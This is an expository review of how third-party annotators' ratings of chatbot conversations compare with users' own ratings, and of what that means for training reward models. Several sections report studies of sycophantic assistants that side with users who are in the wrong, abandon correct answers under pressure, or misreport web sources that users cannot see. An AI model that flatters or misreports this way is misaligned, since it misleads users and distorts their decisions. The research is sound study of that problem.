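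Readers could do better or worse at judging a chat than these scores suggest. Choosing among 28 labels is hard, and a reader who picks joy when the author picked excitement gets no credit, whereas rating a conversation mostly requires telling a pleased user from an annoyed one. Authors also labelled posts that could be up to a year old, and Li and colleagues suspected that some of those labels were careless. But users can hide their feelings more easily in a polite exchange than in a single post, which could make chats harder to judge.

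The customer-service experiment is closer to chatbot use. Each participant had 12 chats, in which the student playing the agent steered the mood towards a good, neutral or bad ending. Afterwards, participants labelled the emotions in their own messages from the first chat, and trained outsiders labelled them too. Labat and colleagues report that the two sets of labels differed notably, matching best for gratitude, anger and neutral messages.

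The two main outside annotators had played the agent earlier, which gave them some advantage over an ordinary contractor. The participants were acting out invented complaints, and they labelled their first chat only after finishing all 12, which took about an hour and a half. Part of the disagreement between the two groups may therefore come from participants who had forgotten how they felt or had never felt much.

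Agreement among outside annotators shows which feelings leave clear traces in text. Three annotators agreed almost perfectly on gratitude (0.96, where 1 is perfect), only weakly on disappointment (0.35) and confusion (0.28), and hardly at all on relief (0.07), which was rare. A developer would particularly want to know about confusion and disappointment, because a confused user may stop typing. High agreement does not prove that readers are right. Troiano and colleagues, cited by Labat and colleagues, asked people to describe events that had caused them a particular emotion, and found that readers agreed more with one another than with the writer about how the writer had judged the event.

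*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change (2026)* offers less direct evidence from chatbots that coach people to exercise. A language model scored the empathy in 237 conversations, and its scores correlated only weakly with users' reports of how useful the advice was, how confident they felt and whether they meant to follow it (0.14 to 0.25 where the correlation was significant). A reader's empathy score is therefore a poor substitute for asking users whether the chat helped. The model may still have judged the empathy correctly, since users did not rate empathy and a kind coach can give useless advice.

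### Facts about the user's life

A developer could in principle tell an annotator about the bookkeeper's savings, since they are a fact about her circumstances. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured how much such facts change a rating. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro general questions about health and money. A language model, OpenAI's o3, then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a particular person whose profile it was given. People with professional experience in health care or finance had invented the profiles to represent low, medium or high vulnerability.

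The same answers scored about 5 ("safe") without a user profile and about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") with the profile of a highly vulnerable person. Profiles of people with low vulnerability left the score unchanged or raised it slightly. The score without a profile was therefore a fair estimate for people with low vulnerability but too high for highly vulnerable people.

To test whether it would help if users supplied the missing facts themselves, Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts from the profile to each question and collected new answers. One version used the facts that regular users said they would be most likely to mention, and another used those that the professionals ranked as most relevant to safe advice. Neither version fully closed the gap between the ratings with and without the profile.

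The people were hypothetical, and nobody checked o3's ratings against human experts, so the two-point drop is only a rough measure. The study also doesn't show that real users would have given the answers a 3. A participant knows the facts about her own life but may not see why they matter. The bookkeeper knew how much she had in the bank and was still delighted with the advice, and an annotator who had her profile might judge it more accurately than she did.

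However, a model annotator may not use such facts well. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as judges of safety and found that they could learn from new information but seldom changed their verdicts when the context conflicted with their existing view of what is safe. This fits with o3's lower scores for vulnerable people, since a model probably already treats debt and chronic illness as reasons for caution. A model might less readily accept that an alarming answer is fine for a nurse, for example.

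### What the annotator can see and the user cannot

Users also see only part of what they are rating. Lang and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT reading web pages for a user, who never sees the pages but can still give the result a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If the assistant misreports a page, the user, like the evaluator with the silent log, cannot see the error, and her rating reflects how believable the summary sounds.

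A developer can give an annotator information that the user lacks, such as the assistant's tool calls, the resulting error messages, the text of the sources and, for some questions, the correct answer. With the full record of the CUDA installation, an evaluator would see the hidden failure and value it at −5 instead of −2, so the assistant would no longer benefit from hiding it. GPT-4o-mini had this kind of access when it read the failed tool calls in the booking environment.

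Here $z$ is that background record and $q$ is how well the assistant really served the user. If both raters judge as well as their information allows, the user's rating is close to $\mathbb{E}[q \mid \tau, h]$ and the annotator's is close to $\mathbb{E}[q \mid \tau, z]$. Each has information the other lacks, so neither is better informed in general.

Access to a log helps annotators little if they can't get through it. Lang and colleagues point out that real logs can run to thousands of lines, and an annotator with ten minutes may see no more of a long log than the user did. An answer key also has a drawback, because a contractor who already knows the answer may find an explanation clear when it would have baffled the person who asked.

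### Which information favours which rater

| Information | Better-placed rater | What can change this |
|---|---|---|
| What the user wanted | User | She states it in the chat |
| What the user already knew, including her circumstances | User | The annotator gets a profile and sees risks she overlooks |
| What the user felt | User | She puts it into words |
| Delay, effort and voice | User | The log includes timings or a recording |
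| What happened afterwards | User, some time later | The developer passes the outcome on to the annotator |
| Tool calls and sources | Annotator with the full record | The record is too long to read, or the product shows it to users |
| The correct answer | Annotator with a key or expertise | The question is about the user's own field |

How much weight each row gets should depend on what the rating is for. Whether a reply comforted a user depends on her feelings, so an annotator who disagrees with her is wrong. Her feelings don't affect whether a program works or a booking exists. Almost every row matters for advice about a job, a debt or an illness. The user has to supply the facts about her life, and someone else may have to point out what they imply.

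Outcomes are unusual because neither rater knows them when the conversation ends. On the evening of the chat, neither the bookkeeper nor the contractor could have known that her manager would retire in the spring. She will probably find out eventually, but the contractor will find out only if someone asks her and adds her answer to the log.

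## How closely third-party ratings match users' own

Users and annotators have different information, so they will sometimes rate the same conversation differently. Several research teams have studied how often this happens by having users rate their own conversations and then having third-party annotators rate the logs.

### What the measures mean

The agreement ratio is the share of conversations to which the user and the annotators gave the same grade. It is higher when people choose between "good" and "bad" than when they choose among five grades. It can also be high because most users gave the same grade. If 80 percent of users were satisfied, an annotator who marked every log "satisfied" without reading it would match 80 percent of them.

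Correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no relation) to 1. Pearson's version uses the ratings themselves and Spearman's uses only their order. A contractor who always gives one point less than the user still correlates perfectly with her. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a correlation of $r$ means that the annotator puts two conversations in the same order as the user with probability

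$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

This is 60 percent for a correlation of 0.3, 70 percent for 0.6 and 86 percent for 0.9. Guessing would give 50 percent.

Chance-corrected measures subtract the agreement that careless raters would reach by luck. Fleiss' kappa compares $P_o$, the share of pairs of ratings of the same conversation that match, with $P_e$, the share that would match if everyone drew grades at random in the proportions the group used overall:

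$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

If 85 percent of pairs match but 82 percent would have matched by luck, kappa is only 0.17. Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same conversation, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings picked at random from the whole set. Alpha can count a 1 against a 5 as a larger disagreement than a 4 against a 5, and it can be calculated even if some annotators did not rate every conversation. Both measures equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and are negative when raters agree less than they would by chance.

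Researchers mostly use kappa and alpha to measure how well annotators agree with one another, not how well they agree with the user. Three contractors could all give the bookkeeper's chat a 2 when she gave it a 5, or their ratings could scatter around hers with no two the same.

### Search conversations

*Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2022) contains the most detailed comparison. Over 45 days, 51 university students and staff typed their own questions to 25 other participants, who searched the web and answered as an AI system would. This produced 1,131 usable conversations in Chinese. Soon after each conversation, the user graded every reply and then the whole conversation from 0 to 4, where 3 meant satisfied and 4 highly satisfied.

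Nine annotators, working in groups of three, then graded the dialogues. Chu and colleagues asked them to put themselves in the user's place as far as possible. Each annotator read the whole dialogue, graded the replies in order and finished with an overall grade. When the three disagreed, they went through several rounds of revision. The researchers compared the median of the three grades with the user's own.

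| Stage | Annotators' agreement with one another (kappa) | Same grade as the user | Same grade, with 3 and 4 merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grades | −0.13 | 33% | 62% |
| After learning that they disagreed | 0.18 | 31% | 62% |
| After seeing the others' first grades | 0.40 | 36% | 64% |
| After discussing the dialogue together | 0.96 | 35% | 63% |

Agreement among the annotators rose from worse than chance to nearly perfect, but they matched users hardly more often than before. Their average distance from the user's grade fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. A senior annotator who read the three annotators' reasons and decided alone did slightly better than the discussion, matching users exactly 38 percent of the time, and 66 percent after merging.

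Agreement between third-party and users' own ratings nearly doubles when grades 3 and 4 are combined, so much of the disagreement over exact grades was about whether a conversation was good or very good. Chu and colleagues therefore recommend only two or three grades for third-party annotation.

The figures in the table probably understate agreement across the whole collection. When all three annotators independently gave the same grade, the user gave it too in 62 percent of dialogues. When two annotators agreed against a third, the user gave the majority grade in 48 percent. These two cases cover more than 85 percent of the dialogues, so the overall rate of exact agreement must have been at least 40 percent, not 33. The 33 percent figure probably describes a subset of dialogues that went through revision, which was only for disputed dialogues.

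Using a set of disputed dialogues also makes the starting kappa look worse. If annotators split two to one on every dialogue, only one in three pairs of annotators would agree, and kappa would be negative whenever the agreement expected by chance was above one third. The annotators as a whole were therefore probably not worse than chance, though the contrast between the kappa column and the others is still informative.

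Users may also differ in how generously they grade, so Chu and colleagues took pairs of dialogues that the same user had graded differently and checked whether the annotators put them in the same order. The annotators' first grades matched the user's order for 71 to 77 percent of pairs, depending on how the researchers combined the three opinions. After discussion, the figure was 71 to 72 percent. In a related test of identifying which of two dialogues the user had found satisfactory, discussion raised accuracy from 65 to 69 percent.

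Chu and colleagues examined, one by one, 33 dialogues in which the user's grade differed from the annotators' by at least two grades. The user was harsher in 29 of them. Eight of these users gave no reason. Another eight complained that replies were too short to be useful, and three that they were too long. The rest mentioned irrelevant, one-sided, slow, aggressive, outdated or disorganised replies, or a failure to ask a clarifying question. In one of the four dialogues where the annotators were harsher, the user suggested the same improvements as the annotators but still gave a high grade.

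Chu and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to annotators not fully understanding the user's circumstances and emotions. Judging by the users' complaints, differing standards seem to matter too. Only two of the 21 users who gave a reason complained about delay, which a transcript normally omits. Most of the others objected to something the annotators could read in the transcript but minded less. For example, a short answer may annoy a paid annotator less than a user who needed the information.

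In a 2022 study that Chu and colleagues cite, Fu and colleagues had users carry out search tasks and crowdworkers rate the results. They also found that the two groups' ratings agreed weakly but followed similar patterns.

### Empathetic chatbots

Agreement was lower when the conversation had an emotional purpose. In *Online vs Offline*, Svikhnushina and Pu (2024) reused 1,920 conversations with four chatbots built to respond with empathy. Participants had acted out assigned emotional situations, then rated how polite, empathetic, likable and repetitive the chatbot was, how much sense it made, and how good the dialogue was overall. Three crowdworkers then read each conversation and answered the same questions.

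These readers barely agreed with one another, with alpha ranging from 0.05 for politeness to 0.11 for overall quality. Their ratings of individual dialogues correlated with the participants' at 0.32. By the formula above, they would rank two conversations in the same order as the participants did about 60 percent of the time.

When Svikhnushina and Pu averaged the ratings for each system, the Pearson correlation between participants and readers rose to 0.97. The Spearman correlation, which uses only the ranking, was only 0.61, and with so few systems to rank, it could have arisen by chance (p = 0.11).

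Svikhnushina and Pu also had GPT-4 rate the conversations, using detailed instructions from their earlier work on approximating participants' judgements. Its ratings matched the participants' own more closely than the human readers' ratings did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.58 for individual dialogues and 0.83 across systems. This may be because GPT-4 rated more consistently than three hurried crowdworkers, rather than because it understood the participants' experience better. Svikhnushina and Pu had to reject a quarter of the crowdworkers' assignments because they were done too quickly or contained contradictory answers.

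### How much of the gap is noise?

When annotators scatter widely, their average can't correlate strongly with anything, even if a large enough crowd would match the user closely. Test theory offers a way to estimate how strong the correlation would be without the scatter. Suppose that annotator $i$ gives the rating

$$a_i = t + e_i$$

where $t$ is the average that a very large crowd of annotators would give and $e_i$ is his personal error. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from $t$. If one annotator's ratings have reliability $\rho_1$, the average of $k$ annotators has reliability

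$$\rho_k = \frac{k\,\rho_1}{1 + (k-1)\,\rho_1}$$

For overall quality in Svikhnushina and Pu's study, alpha was 0.11. Taking this as the reliability of one annotator, the average of three has a reliability of $0.33/1.22$, or about 0.27. Its correlation with any other rating cannot be expected to exceed the square root of that, 0.52. The observed correlation of 0.32 is therefore a large part of what was attainable, and dividing the two gives the corrected correlation:

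$$\frac{0.32}{\sqrt{0.27}} \approx \frac{0.32}{0.52} \approx 0.62$$

The same formulas predict what the developer would gain by hiring more annotators.

| Annotators per conversation | Reliability of their average | Expected correlation with the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| 30 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.62 |

The corrected correlation of 0.62 is close to GPT-4's 0.58, which fits the idea that the crowdworkers mostly rated noisily rather than being unable to tell what participants felt. But a correlation of 0.62 accounts for only about 38 percent of the variation in users' ratings, and adding more annotators would not account for the rest.

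The correction depends on several assumptions:

- Alpha must be a fair estimate of one annotator's reliability. The estimate is sensitive to small errors here. With an alpha of 0.05 instead of 0.11, the corrected correlation would be 0.87.
- The 0.32 must describe the average of the three overall ratings, since the alpha of 0.11 is for overall quality.
- The annotators' errors must be independent of one another and of the user's rating. If a confident sentence misleads all three, their shared mistake becomes part of $t$ and the correction leaves it in place.
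- The user's own rating must contain no noise. This is unlikely, since people often change their answers when someone asks them again. If users' ratings had a reliability of 0.7, the corrected correlation would rise to about 0.74.

Chu and colleagues' result seems at first to contradict a noise explanation, because their annotators ended up agreeing almost completely and still did not match users. Putting their final kappa of 0.96 into the formula would give a reliability of 0.99, which would leave almost no noise to explain the mismatch.

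But the formula does not apply after a discussion, because the three grades are no longer independent. If one annotator persuades the other two to accept a wrong grade, all three share the error. The discussion also seems to have changed the combined grade very little. Chu and colleagues found that the group usually settled on the grade a majority had already given, so its match with the user had little room to improve. Their result shows that getting annotators to agree with each other does not make them agree with users, but it does not show how closely twenty independent annotators would have matched users.

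The annotators' grades from before any discussion support the noise explanation more strongly. With grades 3 and 4 merged, users matched the annotators in 91 percent of dialogues where all three independently agreed, but in only 68 percent of those where one dissented. Noise would produce this pattern, because three independent readers are unlikely to make the same random error. The pattern could also arise because some dialogues are so clearly good that anyone would rate them highly.

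### Annotators who agree with one another but not with the user

A better test of the noise explanation needs annotators who are reliable without consulting one another. *Analyzing Differences in Subjective Annotations by Participants and Third-party Annotators* (Komatani, Takeda and Okada, 2023) used five such annotators for each of 155 spoken conversations in Japanese. The participants chatted for 15 to 20 minutes with an animated character controlled by a hidden operator, and then answered 18 questions about rapport, such as whether the dialogue had been boring or friendly. The annotators watched the whole conversation on video and answered the same questions from a third-party perspective.

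Komatani and colleagues' five annotators were consistent with one another. Cronbach's alpha, which estimates the reliability of their average, ranged from 0.81 to 0.88 for average rapport. With that reliability, their average could have correlated with participants' own ratings at 0.90 or higher, but the actual correlation was 0.34. Correcting for the annotators' noise raises it only to between 0.36 and 0.38. Disagreement among the annotators can therefore explain very little of the gap, though noise in the participants' own answers may explain some of it.

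The annotators' ratings matched the participants' own most closely on whether the conversation had been unsatisfying (0.38), engrossing (0.35) or boring (0.32). They matched least on whether it had been friendly (0.13), positive (0.09) or cooperative (0.07). These annotators could see and hear the participants, unlike a contractor who has only a transcript.

Komatani and colleagues also had 60 people, 30 from this group and 30 from an earlier round of recordings, watch the video right after their chat and rate how much they had enjoyed each exchange. The annotators' average ratings correlated with these at 0.43, but the correlation varied widely between people: it was 0.79 for one participant and 0.01 for another. Among the 155, the annotators agreed more with one another about the enjoyment of participants who had described themselves as agreeable, perhaps because such people try harder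 to show what they feel.

Komatani and colleagues point out that machine-learning models usually predict third-party sentiment ratings better than participants' own ratings, because the models can use the same outward signs as the annotators. Developers should therefore be careful about choosing third-party labels on the grounds that a reward model fits them well, since the good fit may only mean that the labels leave out whatever the user did not show.

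### Style and personal preference

The chatbots in the empathy study were already several years old, whereas *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Crowdworkers either described an emotional experience to the model or asked it about a topic such as the piano. They then rated how much they liked the conversation and how similar the model's way of speaking was to theirs. Three outsiders rated 96 of the 314 conversations, answering as if they were the user.

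Agreement among the third-party annotators (alpha) ranged from −0.09 to 0.24. Their ratings of how likeable a conversation was correlated with the user's at 0.14 for emotional experiences and 0.35 for factual topics. For similarity of style, the correlations were −0.28 for emotional experiences and 0.01 for factual topics. Chance could easily produce the negative figure with only about 50 conversations of each type, but neither correlation is evidence that annotators could tell whether users felt the model spoke like them. This matters because users' own ratings of style correlated strongly with how much they liked the conversation (0.75 and 0.67).

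One user who was preparing a tax return gave the model a 2 for similarity, while the third-party annotators' average was 4.33. The user began rather formally, the model answered with "Ah" and "huh", and the user later became more casual too. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the annotators noticed the two styles converging, while the user remembered having to adapt.

The noise correction shows that similar correlations can have different causes. The first three rows of the table use alpha as the reliability of a single annotator, and the last uses Cronbach's alpha for the average of five annotators.

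| What people rated | Observed correlation with users | Reliability of annotators' average | Highest expected correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality of empathetic chatbots (Svikhnushina and Pu) | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Liking for chats on factual topics (Numaya and colleagues) | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Liking for chats on emotional experiences (Numaya and colleagues) | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.21 |
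| Rapport in spoken chats (Komatani and colleagues) | 0.34 | 0.81 to 0.88 | 0.90 to 0.94 | 0.36 to 0.38 |

More annotators should help considerably in the first two cases but hardly at all in the last. The two figures from Numaya and colleagues come from small samples, so the difference between factual and emotional conversations is only tentative.

Numaya and colleagues also had GPT-4o estimate similarity of style, and report that its scores correlated more strongly with outsiders' ratings than with users' for most of the qualities they compared. For similarity of style, though, its scores correlated more strongly with users' ratings in the emotional conversations (0.17 against 0.07). The general pattern is consistent with Svikhnushina and Pu's finding about GPT-4, because a model can agree more with outsiders than with users and still predict users' ratings better than the outsiders do.

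### One general impression

Annotators who answer many questions about a log may be making only a few separate judgements. For *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) asked 124 crowdworkers to rate 200 written conversations in which one person recommended films to another. The workers rated 18 qualities, including accuracy, usefulness, trust and rapport. After removing careless workers, the researchers had about five ratings of each conversation.

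The ratings showed a marked halo effect, in which a rater's general impression influences their scores for particular qualities. Satisfaction, trust and the intention to use the system again formed one tight cluster, and accuracy, understanding, ease of use and transparency formed another. The two clusters were also closely related. Rapport and humanness were less closely related to the others, but annotators also agreed least on them.

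| Quality | Reliability of one annotator | Reliability of the average of about five |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Explainability | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Rapport | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.41 |

By the same square-root rule, one annotator's rating of humanness would be expected to correlate with a user's at no more than 0.35, even if a very large crowd of annotators would have agreed with the user exactly. Müller and colleagues could not measure the actual match because they had no ratings from the users themselves. They warn against treating the score of a single annotator or language model as the truth.

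They also found that annotators differed greatly in severity. A stricter measure of reliability, which counts consistent differences in harshness between annotators as error, was zero for 17 of the 18 qualities. The annotators still agreed to some extent on which conversations were better. Comparing conversations is therefore safer than interpreting one annotator's score on its own, provided that the same people rate all the conversations.

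Komatani and colleagues saw something similar in their rapport questions. In a statistical analysis of common patterns in the answers, a single dimension, roughly positive against negative, accounted for 79 percent of the variation in annotators' answers but only 48 percent in participants'. They conclude that participants were drawing on more complicated impressions. They may be right, but the comparison favours that conclusion because the annotators' answers were averages of five people. Averaging removes individual quirks, which makes one common pattern stand out more.

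### Adding up the turns

Annotators' ratings of single replies also tend to match their own overall ratings better than they match users' overall ratings. *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2021) used 687 conversations between real users and a spoken assistant. Users rated each conversation when it ended. An annotator later rated the whole conversation and marked whether each of the assistant's replies had a problem. The average of the reply marks correlated reasonably well with the annotators' overall ratings, but not with the users'.

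Ghazarian and colleagues point out that annotators could reread the conversation, whereas users had only heard it and might have forgotten parts. Another, simpler explanation is that the same annotator gave both kinds of rating, so their personal standards affected both.

In the search conversations, both users and annotators graded every reply. Chu and colleagues tested how well these grades identified which of two conversations a user had found satisfactory. The median of the annotators' grades was right 65 percent of the time, and the median of the user's own grades was right 86 percent of the time. Users had graded the replies just before grading the conversation, which probably encouraged them to be consistent. Even so, an overall score built from third-party grades of each reply is likely to miss much of what users thought of the whole conversation.

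Annotators matched users somewhat better on single replies than on whole conversations. In Chu and colleagues' comparison, annotators' first grades matched the user's for 68 percent of replies and 62 percent of conversations when the top two grades were merged. A single reply gives people fewer things to weigh differently. It is less clear which replies most affect the overall grade. Chu and colleagues predicted users' overall grades best when they gave early turns more weight, while Ghazarian and colleagues found that later turns had more effect in speech.

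### Ranking systems and judging single conversations

Third-party ratings are most useful for comparing systems, because averaging over many logs removes much of the error. If the gap between the annotators' average and the user's rating typically varies by one grade from log to log, the average gap over 400 logs would vary by only $1/\sqrt{400}$, or 0.05, of a grade. A developer comparing users' ratings of a new assistant and an old one could then detect a difference of a quarter of a grade, even though the third-party ratings of individual logs are inaccurate.

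Comparing systems by annotators' ratings works only if the annotators' errors do not favour one system. If annotators are more lenient about short replies than users are, as the complaints in Chu and colleagues' disputed dialogues suggest, they will rate a terse assistant higher than its users do. Reading more logs would not help, because annotators would make the same error in each one.

Third-party readers are also worse at detecting small differences between systems than the correlation of 0.97 suggests. The participants in Svikhnushina and Pu's study rated the chatbots differently depending on whether the situation was happy or unhappy, but the readers did not. The readers clearly distinguished only one of the four chatbots from the rest. One system that is far better or worse than the others can produce a very high Pearson correlation by itself, which would explain why the correlation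 of the rankings was so much lower. Third-party ratings are therefore adequate for telling a poor assistant from a good one, but a developer choosing between two good ones should also check users' own ratings.

Training a reward model, like comparing systems, combines many ratings. With thousands of them, independent errors mostly slow the learning, but errors that annotators share become part of what the model rewards. The corrected correlation is therefore more informative here than the raw one. At 0.62, collecting more labels could bring the model closer to users' own ratings, but at 0.37, the value for rapport, the model will mostly learn what looks pleasant to an outsider.

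Third-party ratings of a single conversation are much too inaccurate to replace the user's own. If three contractors rated the bookkeeper's conversation and another user's, and their average ratings correlated with users' ratings at 0.32, they would correctly identify the more satisfied user only about six times in ten. A developer who needs to know whether a particular person was satisfied, for example to adapt the assistant to them or to follow up on a bad experience, has to ask that person.

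## When the user is pleased and the outside reader is not

The bookkeeper closed the chat feeling better than she had in months. A contractor who notices that the assistant never asked about money may give the same chat the lowest grade. Asking the bookkeeper would settle whether she was satisfied, but not whether a developer should train the assistant to give such advice again. Collecting more ratings of either kind would not resolve the disagreement, because the two raters may be answering different questions.

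### What a rating can be about

A good rating can mean that the conversation felt good, that the replies were good, or that the user benefited. Suppose a student shows an assistant an essay with six real faults the night before it is due. If the assistant tells him it is ready to hand in, he feels fine, but the review was poor and he will get a lower mark than he could have. Listing the faults would be a good review, but it would upset him, and it may not help him if they would take a week to fix.

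The user knows best how the conversation felt and has the right to decide that question. Authority over the quality of the replies belongs to whoever has the relevant facts and skill. An annotator who teaches writing can overrule a student user, but a nurse who asks about a wound dressing can overrule the annotator.

Judging whether the user is better off requires both a prediction and a value judgement. A careers adviser could probably predict better than the bookkeeper how long it will take her to find another job. But only she can say how much a steady income matters to her compared with never seeing her manager again.

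A thumbs-up doesn't show what the user liked about a reply. Han and colleagues found that people often leave a heart to end a chat warmly. Such a heart mostly reflects how the chat felt, but training on it rewards the whole reply, including any bad advice.

### The argument for the user

The simplest argument for counting a user's rating is that she knows best what the conversation was like for her and reports this in her rating.

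The first step is hard to dispute, because outsiders' ratings track users' own only loosely. The second is weaker, since people also give good ratings out of politeness or because their day has improved. The conclusion also depends on the premise that developers should train for the user's experience of the conversation. That is nearly true of a chat meant to keep someone company, but not of help with a tax return, since the tax office may reject a return even if the user was delighted with the help.

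Whatever she knows, the user has a right to run her own life. That is a good reason to defer to her rating if it affects only her own assistant, but it doesn't give her a right to decide what other people hear. If she prefers encouragement to caution about her own job, a contractor shouldn't mark the encouragement down. In ordinary training, though, her thumbs-up also makes the assistant more likely to encourage the next person who asks, who may have rent due on Friday and would have wanted a warning.

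### The argument for the outsider

One reason to use an outside rater is that the conversation may have shaped the standard the user applies when rating it. If a salesman convinces a customer that only fools compare prices, the customer's satisfaction is poor evidence that he paid a fair price. An outside rater's standard did not come from the conversation, so their rating is more independent evidence.

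An independent standard can still be wrong. The contractor got his standard from somewhere too, perhaps from his parents, his employer or the rulebook. If he thinks nobody should give up a secure job, he will mark down every conversation that ends in a resignation, even when resigning was wise.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) raise a version of this worry about AI itself. They hold that values are personal and that each person has to discover their own, so an assistant that substitutes its value judgements for the user's may disempower her, even with good intentions. Training on the contractor's ratings could have the same effect, because the assistant would then press his values on users.

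The argument for relying on an outside annotator also risks discounting good conversations, because teaching a user something also changes the standard by which she rates the conversation. That change should count against her rating only if flattery, pressure or falsehood caused it. An annotator can sometimes detect these in the transcript without sharing the user's values, and so can more reliably judge whether the assistant's claims were true and whether it left out an obvious risk than whether the user made the right choice.

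### Agreement and approval

Several experiments have tested whether people reward an assistant for siding with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how often 11 models did so. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all by posters the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the poster was not at fault in 51 percent of cases.

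Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people read about a dispute of this kind and one AI reply, which either took the writer's side or agreed with the community. They answered questions about the dispute as if they were the writer. In the second, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic version of a model, both set up by the researchers.

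| Effect of the sycophantic version | People who read a reply | People who chatted about their own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |

In both experiments, participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again, though they were less willing to apologise or make amends.

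Whether that left them worse off depends on who was at fault. In the first experiment, forum members had judged this, but they were outsiders themselves. In the second, Cheng and colleagues asked for ambiguous conflicts and heard only one side, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The first experiment also compared a reply that agreed with the writer to one that blamed the writer, so some of the 9 percent may reflect participants disliking criticism rather than liking flattery.

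Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, separated these possibilities by adding a neutral assistant, which offered several perspectives without taking a side. Each of 500 people discussed a personal situation with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o: one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them. They then chose which they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic version received 54.6 percent of the choices, compared with a third under an even split.

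Those who chose it were more likely than the others to report that it had understood them best, but no more likely to report that it had given the most useful advice. In another of their experiments, 391 people talked to either the sycophantic or the neutral version and rated the kinds of support they had received. The sycophantic version scored higher on understanding, validation and certainty, but not clearly higher on practical advice or new perspectives. People can evidently distinguish how a conversation felt from how useful its content was when asked about each separately.

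Ibrahim and colleagues also measured outcomes closer to whether users were better off. Over three weeks, 1,364 people either had 12 conversations with one of the three versions or had none. Those who used the sycophantic version found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them. But by the end they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who used the neutral version (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small, and the researchers treated this measure as exploratory. They found no difference in time spent with others or in general emotional well-being.

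### Accuracy and approval in everyday tasks

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed one to be objective, putting accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful. They instructed another to be mildly sycophantic and a third to be strongly sycophantic, and gave the baseline no special instructions. They tested how often each version still gave the right answer after a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong one. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions and rated it on five-point scales.

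| Version | Right answers after repeated pressure | Respect, compared with objective version | Satisfaction, compared with objective version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The objective version was the most accurate and the least liked. Among the other three, approval hardly changed even as accuracy fell sharply. The baseline already agreed with users much of the time, and Naveed and Fain found no sign that extra flattery increased approval. A developer who trained on such ratings would have a reason to move away from the objective version but little reason to make a model more agreeable than the baseline.

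But people did not knowingly prefer wrong answers. The accuracy figures come from a benchmark, while the people discussed matters of opinion, where there was often no right answer. In a second study, 198 other people each used one of the versions for feedback on emails they had written. A model graded the final emails without being told which version had helped, and the grades did not differ significantly. For easy tasks like these, a more agreeable assistant may not harm the user, and an outsider who penalised it would be wrong to assume that it did.

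### Do outside readers object?

Outsiders can correct for users' liking for agreement only if they don't share it. In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, people who only read a reply had no stake in the dispute, yet they rated sycophantic replies 9 percent higher, just as people who discussed their own conflicts did. However, they were answering from the writer's point of view. Asking annotators to put themselves in the user's place, as Chu and colleagues did, may lead them to adopt the user's liking for agreement too.

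In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked two samples of nearly 300 people to judge a chatbot after each person read someone else's conversation with it. The researchers had made the chatbot either sycophantic or challenging, and readers easily told the two apart. Their ratings of sycophancy fell into three parts, which related quite differently to their opinion of the chatbot.

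| What readers noticed | Correlation with trust | Correlation with rated quality of information |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive flattery and eagerness to please | −0.26 and −0.34 | −0.27 and −0.33 |
| Uncritical agreement | −0.01 and 0.02 | −0.08 and 0.00 |
| Enthusiasm | 0.24 and 0.25 | 0.26 and 0.26 |

Readers thought less of a chatbot that grovelled, but they didn't think its information was worse when it merely agreed with everything. Training on ratings like these would probably teach an assistant to stop complimenting users but keep agreeing with them, though agreement is more likely than compliments to mislead someone who is wrong.

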